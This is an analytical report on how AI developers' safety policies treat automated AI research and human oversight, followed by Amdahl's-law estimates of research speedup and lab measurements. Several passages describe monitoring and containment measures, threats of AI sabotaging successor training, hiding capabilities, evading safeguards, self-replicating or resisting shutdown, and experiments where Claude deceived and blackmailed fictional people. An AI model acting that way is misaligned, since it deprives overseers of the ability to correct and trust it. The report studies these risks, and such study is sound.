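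OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition* quotes OpenAI as saying that a High system could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one would open unprecedented new pathways. For self-improvement, the High level describes a laboratory where people direct the research and each has an excellent assistant. The Critical level describes full automation, but OpenAI also lets a measure of speed qualify, and a team of people with very fast agents might in principle reach that speed.

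The safety statements are weakest on who decides that a model has crossed the line and what happens then. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* says that outside bodies tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber dangers, but nobody outside OpenAI tested it for self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that in 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

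OpenAI's public statements go further than its framework. The company concedes that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and it said in September that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It worries that AI would advance faster than people can understand or supervise, and that people would gradually lose practical control over how developers build it. Anthropic gave a similar warning in June and wanted the world to keep the option of slowing or pausing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*.

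### METR's objection about partial automation

In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not support it.

Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's own staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too small a sample, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence that came in after the model's release, including its own tests and the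 absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

METR's most relevant objection was that Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated, which could contribute to the same danger. In other words, Anthropic had shown that its model could not replace its researchers and concluded from this that the model could not speed them up dangerously.

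Suppose a developer needs three months to test each new generation of models for dangerous abilities, and a new generation arrives every six months. If agents working under human direction triple the pace, a new generation arrives every two months, before the testers have finished with the last one. People still choose every experiment, but they know less than before about the systems they are releasing. A speedup in AI research can therefore be unsafe even when people direct it, because other forms of oversight may not keep up.

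METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes. In that version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still does not think that Anthropic adequately supports its conclusion.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, a 186-page document, followed in August. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic this time considered acceleration short of full automation and found that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It rated the risk from automated research "low" and held that its models had not met the threshold, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, losing their ability to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. The company also raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings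 from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### What Anthropic would do at the threshold

The safeguards Anthropic plans for automated research would let people see what AI systems do without requiring people to decide it. The company aims for what it calls "eyes on everything". It would keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, troubling behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that departs from Claude's constitution, the document that sets out Claude's values. Humans would still supervise, but AI would do much of the monitoring.

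Some of the safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing the models. Anthropic recommends that developers at this stage show that malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory that obeyed its directors perfectly could still be dangerous if the directors were few and ill-intentioned.

One reporting rule applies to full autonomy as such. Anthropic commits to covering in its Risk Reports any internal model it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This isn't limited to research on AI, so a model that ran a biology programme on its own would qualify. But Anthropic would only have to publish an analysis, and could continue the work.

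Until February 2026, Anthropic was unconditionally committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company deploy or store a model if its abilities were far enough from the next threshold or if the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional commitment. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

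Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do, and if a careful one stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. The careful developer also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on rivals. Anthropic will delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race with a careless rival, when the temptation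 to let AI run the research would be greatest. The company can still pause whenever it thinks it should, as Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April.

The rewrite also removed an earlier warning level. The old policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule that out with confidence. Two weeks later it issued the new policy. The current version has no threshold for entry-level work, although Anthropic accepts that an earlier or more easily measured threshold might be sensible.

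### Long unsupervised action on real systems

All three companies are concerned with what an AI system can access and what it might do with that access, and none sets a threshold by how long the system works without a person. By this logic, an agent that spends a week on a mathematical proof inside an isolated computer is less worrying than one that spends ten minutes with access to the company's own servers.

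Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets, that people rely on heavily, and that can both pursue a goal on their own and conceal that they are doing so. The danger is sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks this applies first to AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence used to judge whether they are safe. While the risk is only just plausible, a developer could argue that its models aren't capable of such sabotage. Later, it would need restrictions on access, review of AI-written code, monitoring, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive.

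Outside AI research, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is the clearest case of a company including the absence of human involvement in its definition of danger. OpenAI classified Astra at this level on 1 September 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, left cyber risks out of the core threats in its August report. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found this odd, though he understood the argument that a cyberattack alone isn't catastrophic enough.

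After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI added rules that apply whatever the agents are working on. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company trains its frontier models with no live internet access, isolates them in layers of sealed environments, and monitors every internal use that involves tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of these environments. Containment matters most during training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's aims. The rules cover an OpenAI model that designs proteins in a simulator as well as one that writes software. They use computing power (Constantin puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%), but they don't require a person to approve each step.

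### Resistance to correction

The third danger is a system that hides from, evades or blocks the people who are supposed to correct it. Google's threshold for this combines situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting a model runs in, with stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. Google classes this as a level at which significant but not severe harm is possible, so it responds more lightly than it does to automated research. If periodic assessments showed too much risk, it might, for example, monitor the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

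OpenAI has no thresholds for models that hide their capabilities, evade safeguards, replicate themselves or prevent their own shutdown. In April 2025 it listed these as "research" categories, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that companies understood these dangers too poorly or had no adequate way to test for them. OpenAI works on the problem through training instead. In October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, so that models would apply human values in unfamiliar situations while remaining subject to human oversight. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* adds that, according to the company, current models don't yet fully meet the spec.

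In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. Claude should not deceive the people responsible for it, sabotage work, copy itself out of their reach, or resist being retrained or shut down. It may still refuse a task it finds wrong and argue its case openly. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect and a model might have bad values without knowing it, so people need to be able to notice and correct the mistake. Anthropic expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

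The constitution does not forbid Claude from working alone for days. A model that chose its own experiments, reported them honestly and stopped when told to would fully comply with it.

Amodei draws a similar line in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where "autonomy risks" are the risks that AI itself turns against people, as opposed to people misusing it. He rejects both the idea that AI will simply do what its makers trained it to do and the idea that it will inevitably seek power. He thinks models are psychologically complicated and can pick up strange motives in training, and he cites Anthropic's own experiments, in which Claude deceived and blackmailed fictional people. He thinks the danger comes from a system that combines high intelligence with the ability to act on its own, pursues its aims consistently and is hard to control. At the time, he thought AI might be only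 a year or two from building its next generation by itself, which would leave people less time to discover such motives.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. At the first limit, a developer would have to show that it can still monitor the model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

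### Biology, chemistry and mathematics

None of the three policies restricts unsupervised AI in biology, chemistry or mathematics because of its autonomy alone. The thresholds for biology and chemistry concern weapons. Anthropic's, for example, covers AI that could "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new biological weapon. These thresholds address the danger from the person using the AI, regardless of how long the AI works. An AI would not cross them merely by running a cancer laboratory by itself, choosing the targets and judging the results.

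Anthropic's automated-research threshold could apply to fields beyond AI, including but not limited to energy, robotics and weapons. A field qualifies if fast progress in it could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Research on how viruses spread might qualify, as might mathematics that broke widely used encryption, but a faster search for Alzheimer's drugs probably wouldn't. Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because it is easier to assess and partly because accelerating it could lead to the dangers in the other fields. The lack of a rule for biology therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic has examined autonomous biology and found it safe.

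Altman and Brockman's proposed limits would apply to a model's general level of ability, so they could hold back a model used only for medicine. Of the proposals discussed here, only this one might require a biologist to do without a more capable system even if it obeyed every instruction and nobody misused it.

The existing thresholds can also affect medicine indirectly, because several of them depend on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer uses it. The AI researcher that Jakub Pachocki has described would work on biology as well as on AI. A system able to run a whole drug programme could probably do much of the work of an AI research team. If it could do all of that work, its developer would have to apply the safeguards for automated AI research, even if the system was never used to work on language models. Those safeguards are tight security, logs, monitoring and evidence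 about the model's aims. They would add expense and some delay, but they would not return the choice of protein to a scientist.

The written policies create only a narrow conflict between speed and oversight. The companies could hand most decisions in drug research to AI without breaking those policies, provided they kept the system secure and could still stop it. The conflict widens if the promised cures need models far better than today's and only AI that builds its own successors can produce those models in time. Amodei's original forecast counted its 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI". Under the safety policies, how developers build that AI, and how much of the work people direct, therefore matters more than who runs the biology laboratory afterwards.

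## How much speed human decisions cost

Developers haven't published a figure for the human-directed speedup, but anyone can estimate it roughly with Amdahl's law. The law gives the overall speedup from the share of a project's time that AI can speed up and how much faster AI makes that share.

### Amdahl's law for a research project

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run side by side. For research, the rule becomes:

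speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the project's original time spent on work AI can accelerate, and *s* is how many times faster AI does that work. If the project originally took one unit of time, it now takes 1 − *p* for the work AI doesn't accelerate plus *p*/*s* for the work it accelerates. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time. For example, if AI does half of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time and runs about 1.8 times faster.

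As AI gets faster, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − *p*). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies this to work that people share with AI. Some decisions in a task fall outside what the agent has learned, and a person has to make these however fast the agent becomes.

The following two projects are invented examples. In each, the steps happen one after another, the work took 100 weeks before AI, and AI does its part 50 times faster.

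The laboratory project is a search for a compound that kills a certain tumour cell. It used to take 100 weeks: 60 for analysis and design, 30 for physical experiments and 10 for human decisions. If AI does the analysis and design, that work takes 1.2 weeks and the whole project takes 41.2. If AI also makes the decisions, its share of the work takes 1.4 weeks and the project takes 31.4.

In the computing project, a team looks for a better way to train a language model. The team used to spend 90 weeks on work that AI can do and 10 on human decisions. The project now takes 11.8 weeks if people still make the decisions (1.8 for the AI's work and 10 for the decisions), or 2 weeks if AI makes them too.

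| Illustration | People decide | AI decides too | Gain from handing over the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory project | 41.2 weeks, 2.4 times faster | 31.4 weeks, 3.2 times faster | 1.3 times |
| Computing project | 11.8 weeks, 8.5 times faster | 2 weeks, 50 times faster | 5.9 times |

Both teams spend 10 weeks on decisions. In the laboratory, the cells take up most of the remaining time, so waiting for people adds little. In the computing project, AI has shortened everything else so much that decisions take up 85% of the remaining time. Autonomy matters most where nothing physical limits the work. AI research is the obvious example, and it is also the field for which developers set their automation thresholds.

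Pure mathematics looks similar. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) guesses that thinking and routine mathematical labour make up perhaps 90% of the bottleneck, and concludes that a tenfold acceleration is plausible. Tenfold is the most the formula allows for a 90% share. If AI did that share of the work 50 times faster, the overall acceleration would be about 8.5-fold.

### What a tenfold speedup requires

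The formula can also be solved for the share of the original time that can stay at its old pace. For an overall speedup of *S*, that share is at most (1/*S* − 1/*s*) / (1 − 1/*s*), where *s* is how many times faster AI does the rest. If AI is 50 times faster, a tenfold speedup allows 0.08/0.98, or about 8%, of the original time to stay at its old pace. The limit is 49% for a twofold speedup, 18% for a fivefold one, and 2% for a 25-fold one.

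In 2024, Amodei forecast a tenfold speedup in biology. The laboratory project's physical experiments take 30% of the original time, so even infinitely fast AI that never waited for a human decision would make the project only 3.3 times faster. A tenfold speedup would also require shorter experiments or fewer of them.

AI might well reduce the number of experiments. Suppose that better predictions let the laboratory team finish in two rounds of design, testing and decision instead of six equal rounds. Every part of the project then takes a third as long. The project takes 13.7 weeks if people make the decisions, 7.3 times faster than before AI, and 10.5 weeks if AI makes them, 9.6 times faster. People could then direct the project and still get most of a tenfold speedup, provided that they accept good advice about which experiments to skip.

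Some human delays in biology have nothing to do with directing research. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists legal negotiations between universities and approvals for access to protected genomic data, which take many months, and peer review, where revisions can take years. He thinks AI currently improves almost none of this. An AI that chose its own experiments would still have to wait for the legal negotiations, so developers can't count all human delay as time that AI autonomy would save.

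### Limited computing power

The computing project above assumes that AI can accelerate everything except the decisions, but AI researchers also wait for chips. They test ideas by training models, and having an agent write the code doesn't make a model train 50 times faster. If 30 of the project's 90 weeks of work are training runs on a fixed stock of chips, AI accelerates only the other 60, as in the laboratory example. Handing over the 10 weeks of decisions then makes the project 1.3 times faster instead of 5.9.

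OpenAI expects chips to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its models. The estimate shows how much of the researchers' work uses chips, but not how long they waited.

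*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* offers a counterargument based on an imaginary AI company with the same chips as today's leaders but far fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with the same chips and an army of fast automated researchers to make much more. The argument is persuasive evidence that extra labour helps, but weak evidence of how much. Removing most of a company's researchers might slow it severely, while adding the same number again might only lengthen the queue for its chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt they know of to estimate how well labour can replace experimental computing power was inconclusive.

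Faster researchers can use the chips better by writing more efficient code, running smaller tests and catching mistakes before a long run starts. If that halved the 30 weeks of training runs, the project would take 26.2 weeks with people deciding and 16.4 weeks without them, which is 1.6 times as fast. The amount that human direction slows AI research could therefore lie anywhere between the two cases in the table. The AI Futures Project forecast a fivefold gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher, which is close to the upper end, where chips hardly limit the work.

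### How long a project takes and how many a person can direct

People want faster science to bring more projects as well as quicker ones. Human direction limits the number of projects in a different way than it limits the speed of each one.

If the 10 weeks of decisions in each project take up all of one scientist's attention, and she works 50 weeks a year, she can direct five laboratory or computing projects a year. The laboratory projects last about 41 weeks each, so she keeps four under way at once and moves between them while the cells grow. The computing projects last about 12 weeks, and she is busy for 10 of them, so she takes them more or less one at a time. If AI decided instead, laboratory space, chips and money would limit the number of projects, rather than her attention.

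Hiring more scientists allows more projects but doesn't shorten them. Ten such scientists could direct 50 projects a year, but each project would still take 41 weeks or 12. Quicker decisions would shorten each project, and they may not require more of anyone's attention, because a result often waits while the person who must judge it is asleep, travelling or planning to discuss it at the next meeting. If the 10 weeks consist of 2 weeks of thought and 8 of waiting, one scientist could direct 25 projects a year, but decisions would still delay each project by the full 10 weeks.

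In the search for a disease treatment, the number of projects may matter more than the speed of each one. If one project in twenty leads to a useful drug, a scientist who directs five projects a year needs about four years to start the twenty that one success takes on average. Four scientists could start all twenty in one year, and the drug would arrive sooner even though no project ran faster.

Blekhman notes that it takes years to train a scientist to direct research independently. Liang assumes that people's work grows with the size of the task, since they have to specify it, verify the result and correct the errors. A scientist who gives agents larger projects may therefore have to pay more attention to each project, and be able to direct fewer of them than she expected.

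### The review queue

Amdahl's law treats the time people need as fixed, but that time can grow. Work waits until somebody checks it, and the queue lengthens whenever work arrives faster than people check it.

If a team can review 50 software changes a week and its agents produce 45, no change waits long. If the agents produce 60, the backlog grows by 10 every week. After 20 weeks it holds 200 changes, and a new one waits four weeks for review. After 40 weeks the wait is eight weeks. The team can slow the agents down, find more reviewers, check each change less thoroughly, or let software do some of the checking.

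Anthropic's engineers now merge several times as much code as they did in 2024, and the company has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. In a test on past work, Anthropic found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of these bugs, so the automated reviewer adds something, but it would have missed too many to replace careful people.

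The best evidence on how an organisation copes comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed software changes that a colleague normally checks) each engineer completed. The company reached this goal in the tenth month. The researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month, and attributed roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI.

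The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

People approved about half of all pull requests without comment throughout. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Before volumes rose, the slowest tenth of changes that received a human comment took about 63 hours or more from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

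The company had told its engineers to produce more, and people gradually examined less of the output. Nobody had to decide that software should ship without human judgement. Human direction of research could plausibly weaken in the same way.

Software quality did not visibly suffer. The company reversed a slightly smaller share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. But these measures miss slow damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to alter a year later. He and colleagues warn that the company was unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending, and that developers chose when to start using it. The size of the productivity gain is therefore uncertain. The shift in review is easier to establish because it rests on counts, but data from one company can't show how common it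 is.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects for AI research at 224 organisations. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a minority of contributors seems to account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, and it later fell below 30%.

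The most common response is to have AI do the checking, but this may not remove the burden. Only 1% of the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) had no experience of AI in code review, and 79% used it to understand changes or guide their reading. Yet 89% also checked whether the AI's comments on a change were valid, a task that didn't exist before. The survey found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulties caused by AI-driven code volume. Interviews suggested that heavier loads lead developers to adopt AI review, so its users may be the developers under the most pressure.

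### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

In AI research, a one-time 8.5-fold speedup might compound, because better models speed up the work on their successors. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask when this would happen. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even without growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips.

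Their basic model weighs the help more capable models give researchers in improving algorithms against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The acceleration sustains itself if making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the pace of further improvements by more than 1%. Otherwise, progress slows unless people add researchers or chips.

The researchers estimate the threshold as follows:

1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the effort put into research has also roughly tripled. To keep up the pace, each doubling of efficiency has therefore needed about a doubling of effort.
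2. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms should raise a model's score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many tests, by about 4.5 points. This follows from past data on how scores rise with computing power.
3. For those 4.5 points to double the research effort by themselves, each point must raise it by about 15%.

They then compare this with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort only about one and a half times, so the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

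Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over the past 16 points may understate the gain from the next one. The figure for research effort also needs updating, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a METR (2026) research note, two of the researchers call their estimate "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

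The people in the fourfold estimate still chose the problems and judged the results, so the 9% describes a loop that people direct. Keeping people in that role also limits how strong the loop can become. If AI in the computing project went from 50 to 100 times faster, the project's overall speedup would rise from 8.5 to 9.2 times with people deciding, and from 50 to 100 times without them. Cunningham and colleagues list the same effect among their bottlenecks, along with chips and data. If agents can help with only some parts of research, further improvements to them help less and less.

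They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. A self-sustaining loop could produce rapid progress in software, mathematics and computational chemistry while messier fields moved slowly. This weakens the medical case for giving up human direction of AI research, because the extra speed might not reach patients. But the researchers also think narrow gains could lead to broad ones, for example if an agent discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

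### Where the formula misleads

Amdahl's formula uses one value of *s* for everything AI does, but AI is much faster at some tasks than at others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to an apple-picking robot. If the robot can reach only the low fruit, its speed on the first hundred apples is a poor guide to its speed on the whole orchard. A developer who measures a 50-fold speedup on easy tasks and uses it as *s* will overestimate the speedup for the whole project.

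Having many agents doesn't guarantee a large *s* either. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers want to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to make a change, test it and learn from the result before they know what to change next. Experiments on AI models also contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, and agents must avoid repeating one another's work. If these limits held AI to 10 times human speed, the computing project would run 5.3 times as fast with people deciding and 10 times as fast without them. Handing over the decisions would then make the project 1.9 times as fast, not 5.9. Because researchers can also invent better ways of dividing the work, Trammell still expects automated research to bring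 a technological explosion, though perhaps a slower one.

The formula also assumes that steps never overlap, but a biologist can study last week's results while this week's cells grow. If the laboratory team made all its decisions during the 30 weeks of experiments, the project would take 31.2 weeks under human direction, slightly less than the 31.4 weeks it takes when AI decides between experiments. A computing team has less waiting time in which to make decisions, unless it is short of chips.

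Lastly, the formula assumes that AI makes decisions as well as people do. If AI chooses worse experiments, the project needs more rounds, and each gain in the table is also the factor by which the rounds can increase before the time saving disappears. The laboratory project breaks even when AI needs 1.3 times as many rounds as people do. If it needed twice as many, the project would take 62.8 weeks, against 41.2 with people deciding. The computing project could go through almost six times as many rounds and still finish sooner without people. Handing over decisions therefore saves time on slow experiments only if the AI's judgement is nearly as good as a scientist's, but a company running fast, cheap experiments could gain speed from an AI whose judgement was clearly worse.

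## What the laboratories measure in their own AI research

Applying Amdahl's law to a real laboratory requires knowing how much of the work AI can speed up and how much faster AI does it. Whether to hand over the decisions as well depends on how good AI's judgement is. Only the companies have the records needed to measure these things, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish some measurements. Nearly all of them come from AI research in which people still chose the problems, so they are mostly evidence about the human-directed speedup.

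### How much of the work AI does

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which applies Epoch AI's automation levels to the company's own research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model chose the rating.

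In August, Claude led 26% of the work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3, where AI does large pieces of the work and people make the decisions. None of the measured work reached AL5.

Claude was rating its own work, and it could rate only what was in the records. A log lists every command an agent ran, but it may not include the conversation in which two engineers decided the experiment was worth running. A rater that relied on the log would give AI too much credit. It could also give AI too little credit if engineers write summaries that present an agent's idea as their own. Having people rate a random part of the sample would show which error is larger.

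The rise since February is harder to interpret than the August level, because the task list comes from July. By then staff were using Claude for jobs that nobody had done before. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 repairs that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic reports that the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. Since nobody would have spent those four years, the repairs added to the work that Claude leads without taking any from people. If many tasks are like this, the index could rise quickly while the older core of the research changed much more slowly.

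The index's main limitation for forecasting is that it combines decisions and labour in a single percentage. If choosing questions and judging results made up 10% of the tasks, AI could lead all the others and the index would reach 90% while people still directed the research. A rise from 26% to 36% could come entirely from labour or entirely from decisions, and only the second would weaken human direction. Anthropic's 378 detailed categories should allow it to publish separate ratings for each phase of research, which would be more informative than the total.

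In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, so they mostly supplied labour. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities.

Counting each of OpenAI's agents as a researcher makes sense only if a day of an agent's work is worth a day of a researcher's. Counting them that way would put the research staff at about four times its real size, but an agent can spend a day on attempts that all fail, and ten agents can spend a day discovering the same thing.

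More than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The figure excludes tasks that failed despite help, and it counts a one-word approval the same as a correction that rescued the project. Either way, an agent that needs help in its fifth hour may have to wait until the next morning, and such delays limit the speedup under human direction.

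Anthropic's comparable figure looks better than OpenAI's, but the two don't show whose agents need less help. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic staff's most open-ended coding tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly finished the job without needing correction, and a Claude model made that judgment. Anthropic sorts these tasks by difficulty and OpenAI sorts its tasks by length, so an open-ended task in Anthropic's data might take twenty minutes. Anthropic also warns that changes in workload can move the rates in the short term.

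### Experiments with a goal fixed in advance

Anthropic has run the same test on every model it releases. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

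The 52-fold speedup applies to the starting code, not to research or even ordinary model training. Anthropic points out that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement that code leaves. A programmer might make wasteful code 50 times faster but save only 10% on code that experts have already tuned. The human figure of 4 is for a single day's work, and a researcher with a week might do much better. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code. It shows a roughly 17-fold improvement in eleven months.

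The test suits AI especially well because every attempt can be measured by how fast the code runs. Claude doesn't have to decide whether faster code is worth having or whether a result is surprising enough to investigate. One Anthropic employee described today's research similarly, saying that people have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. At that speed, the computing project described earlier would go about five times faster with people still making the decisions.

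Agents had more freedom in Anthropic's project on weak supervisors and strong models, where they closed 97% of the performance gap and two researchers closed 23%. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, while the researchers worked for about a week, or around 80 hours between them. Anthropic doesn't report how far the agents had got after their first 80 hours, or what the researchers would have achieved in 800.

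Unequal hours may not matter much to a company, since it can run many agents at once and 800 agent-hours cost $18,000 in computing, or about $22 an hour. The scoring matters more for a forecast. The human-written rubric could score each attempt automatically, but a high score did not guarantee that a method would work well on production-scale models. People discovered this only by checking the method against a question the rubric didn't cover. Agents that chose their own rubrics would have had to notice this problem themselves.

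### Choosing the next step

The closest thing to a test of research judgement in Anthropic's published data uses real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that sent the session off course before it recovered. It showed various Claude models only what had happened before each detour and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

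Anthropic compared its models' suggestions with researchers' decisions at moments when the decision was known to have gone badly, which put the researchers at a disadvantage. A judge rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as better than the researcher's decision 51% of the time. In April 2026, the figure for Mythos Preview was 64%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way because there were only 129 moments. In about a third of these moments, the judge did not consider Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's decision.

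To check whether the judge was biased towards the models, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had already made a strong choice. The models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time, which gives some reassurance that the judge was not biased. The result is also important evidence about what would happen if AI took over the decisions.

If researchers choose badly in one decision out of five and well in the rest, the two results together imply that the model has the better suggestion in about 29% of all decisions (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%). Replacing the researcher with the model would then leave most decisions no better, and many of them worse. The model would have the better suggestion in half of all decisions only if researchers chose badly in more than two-thirds of them. The calculation is crude because Anthropic picked clear successes and clear mistakes,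 while most decisions probably fall in between. It also ignores how much better or worse the model's suggestions are.

On the same figures, a researcher who could always recognise the better of the two suggestions would improve 29% of the decisions by asking the model first, without giving up human direction. In practice, the researcher would sometimes reject good advice or accept bad advice, and reading the suggestions takes time. Worse decisions may still be acceptable if they come much sooner, as in the computing project. The test doesn't show whether the added speed would outweigh the worse decisions, because it measures the quality of single decisions, not how long whole projects take.

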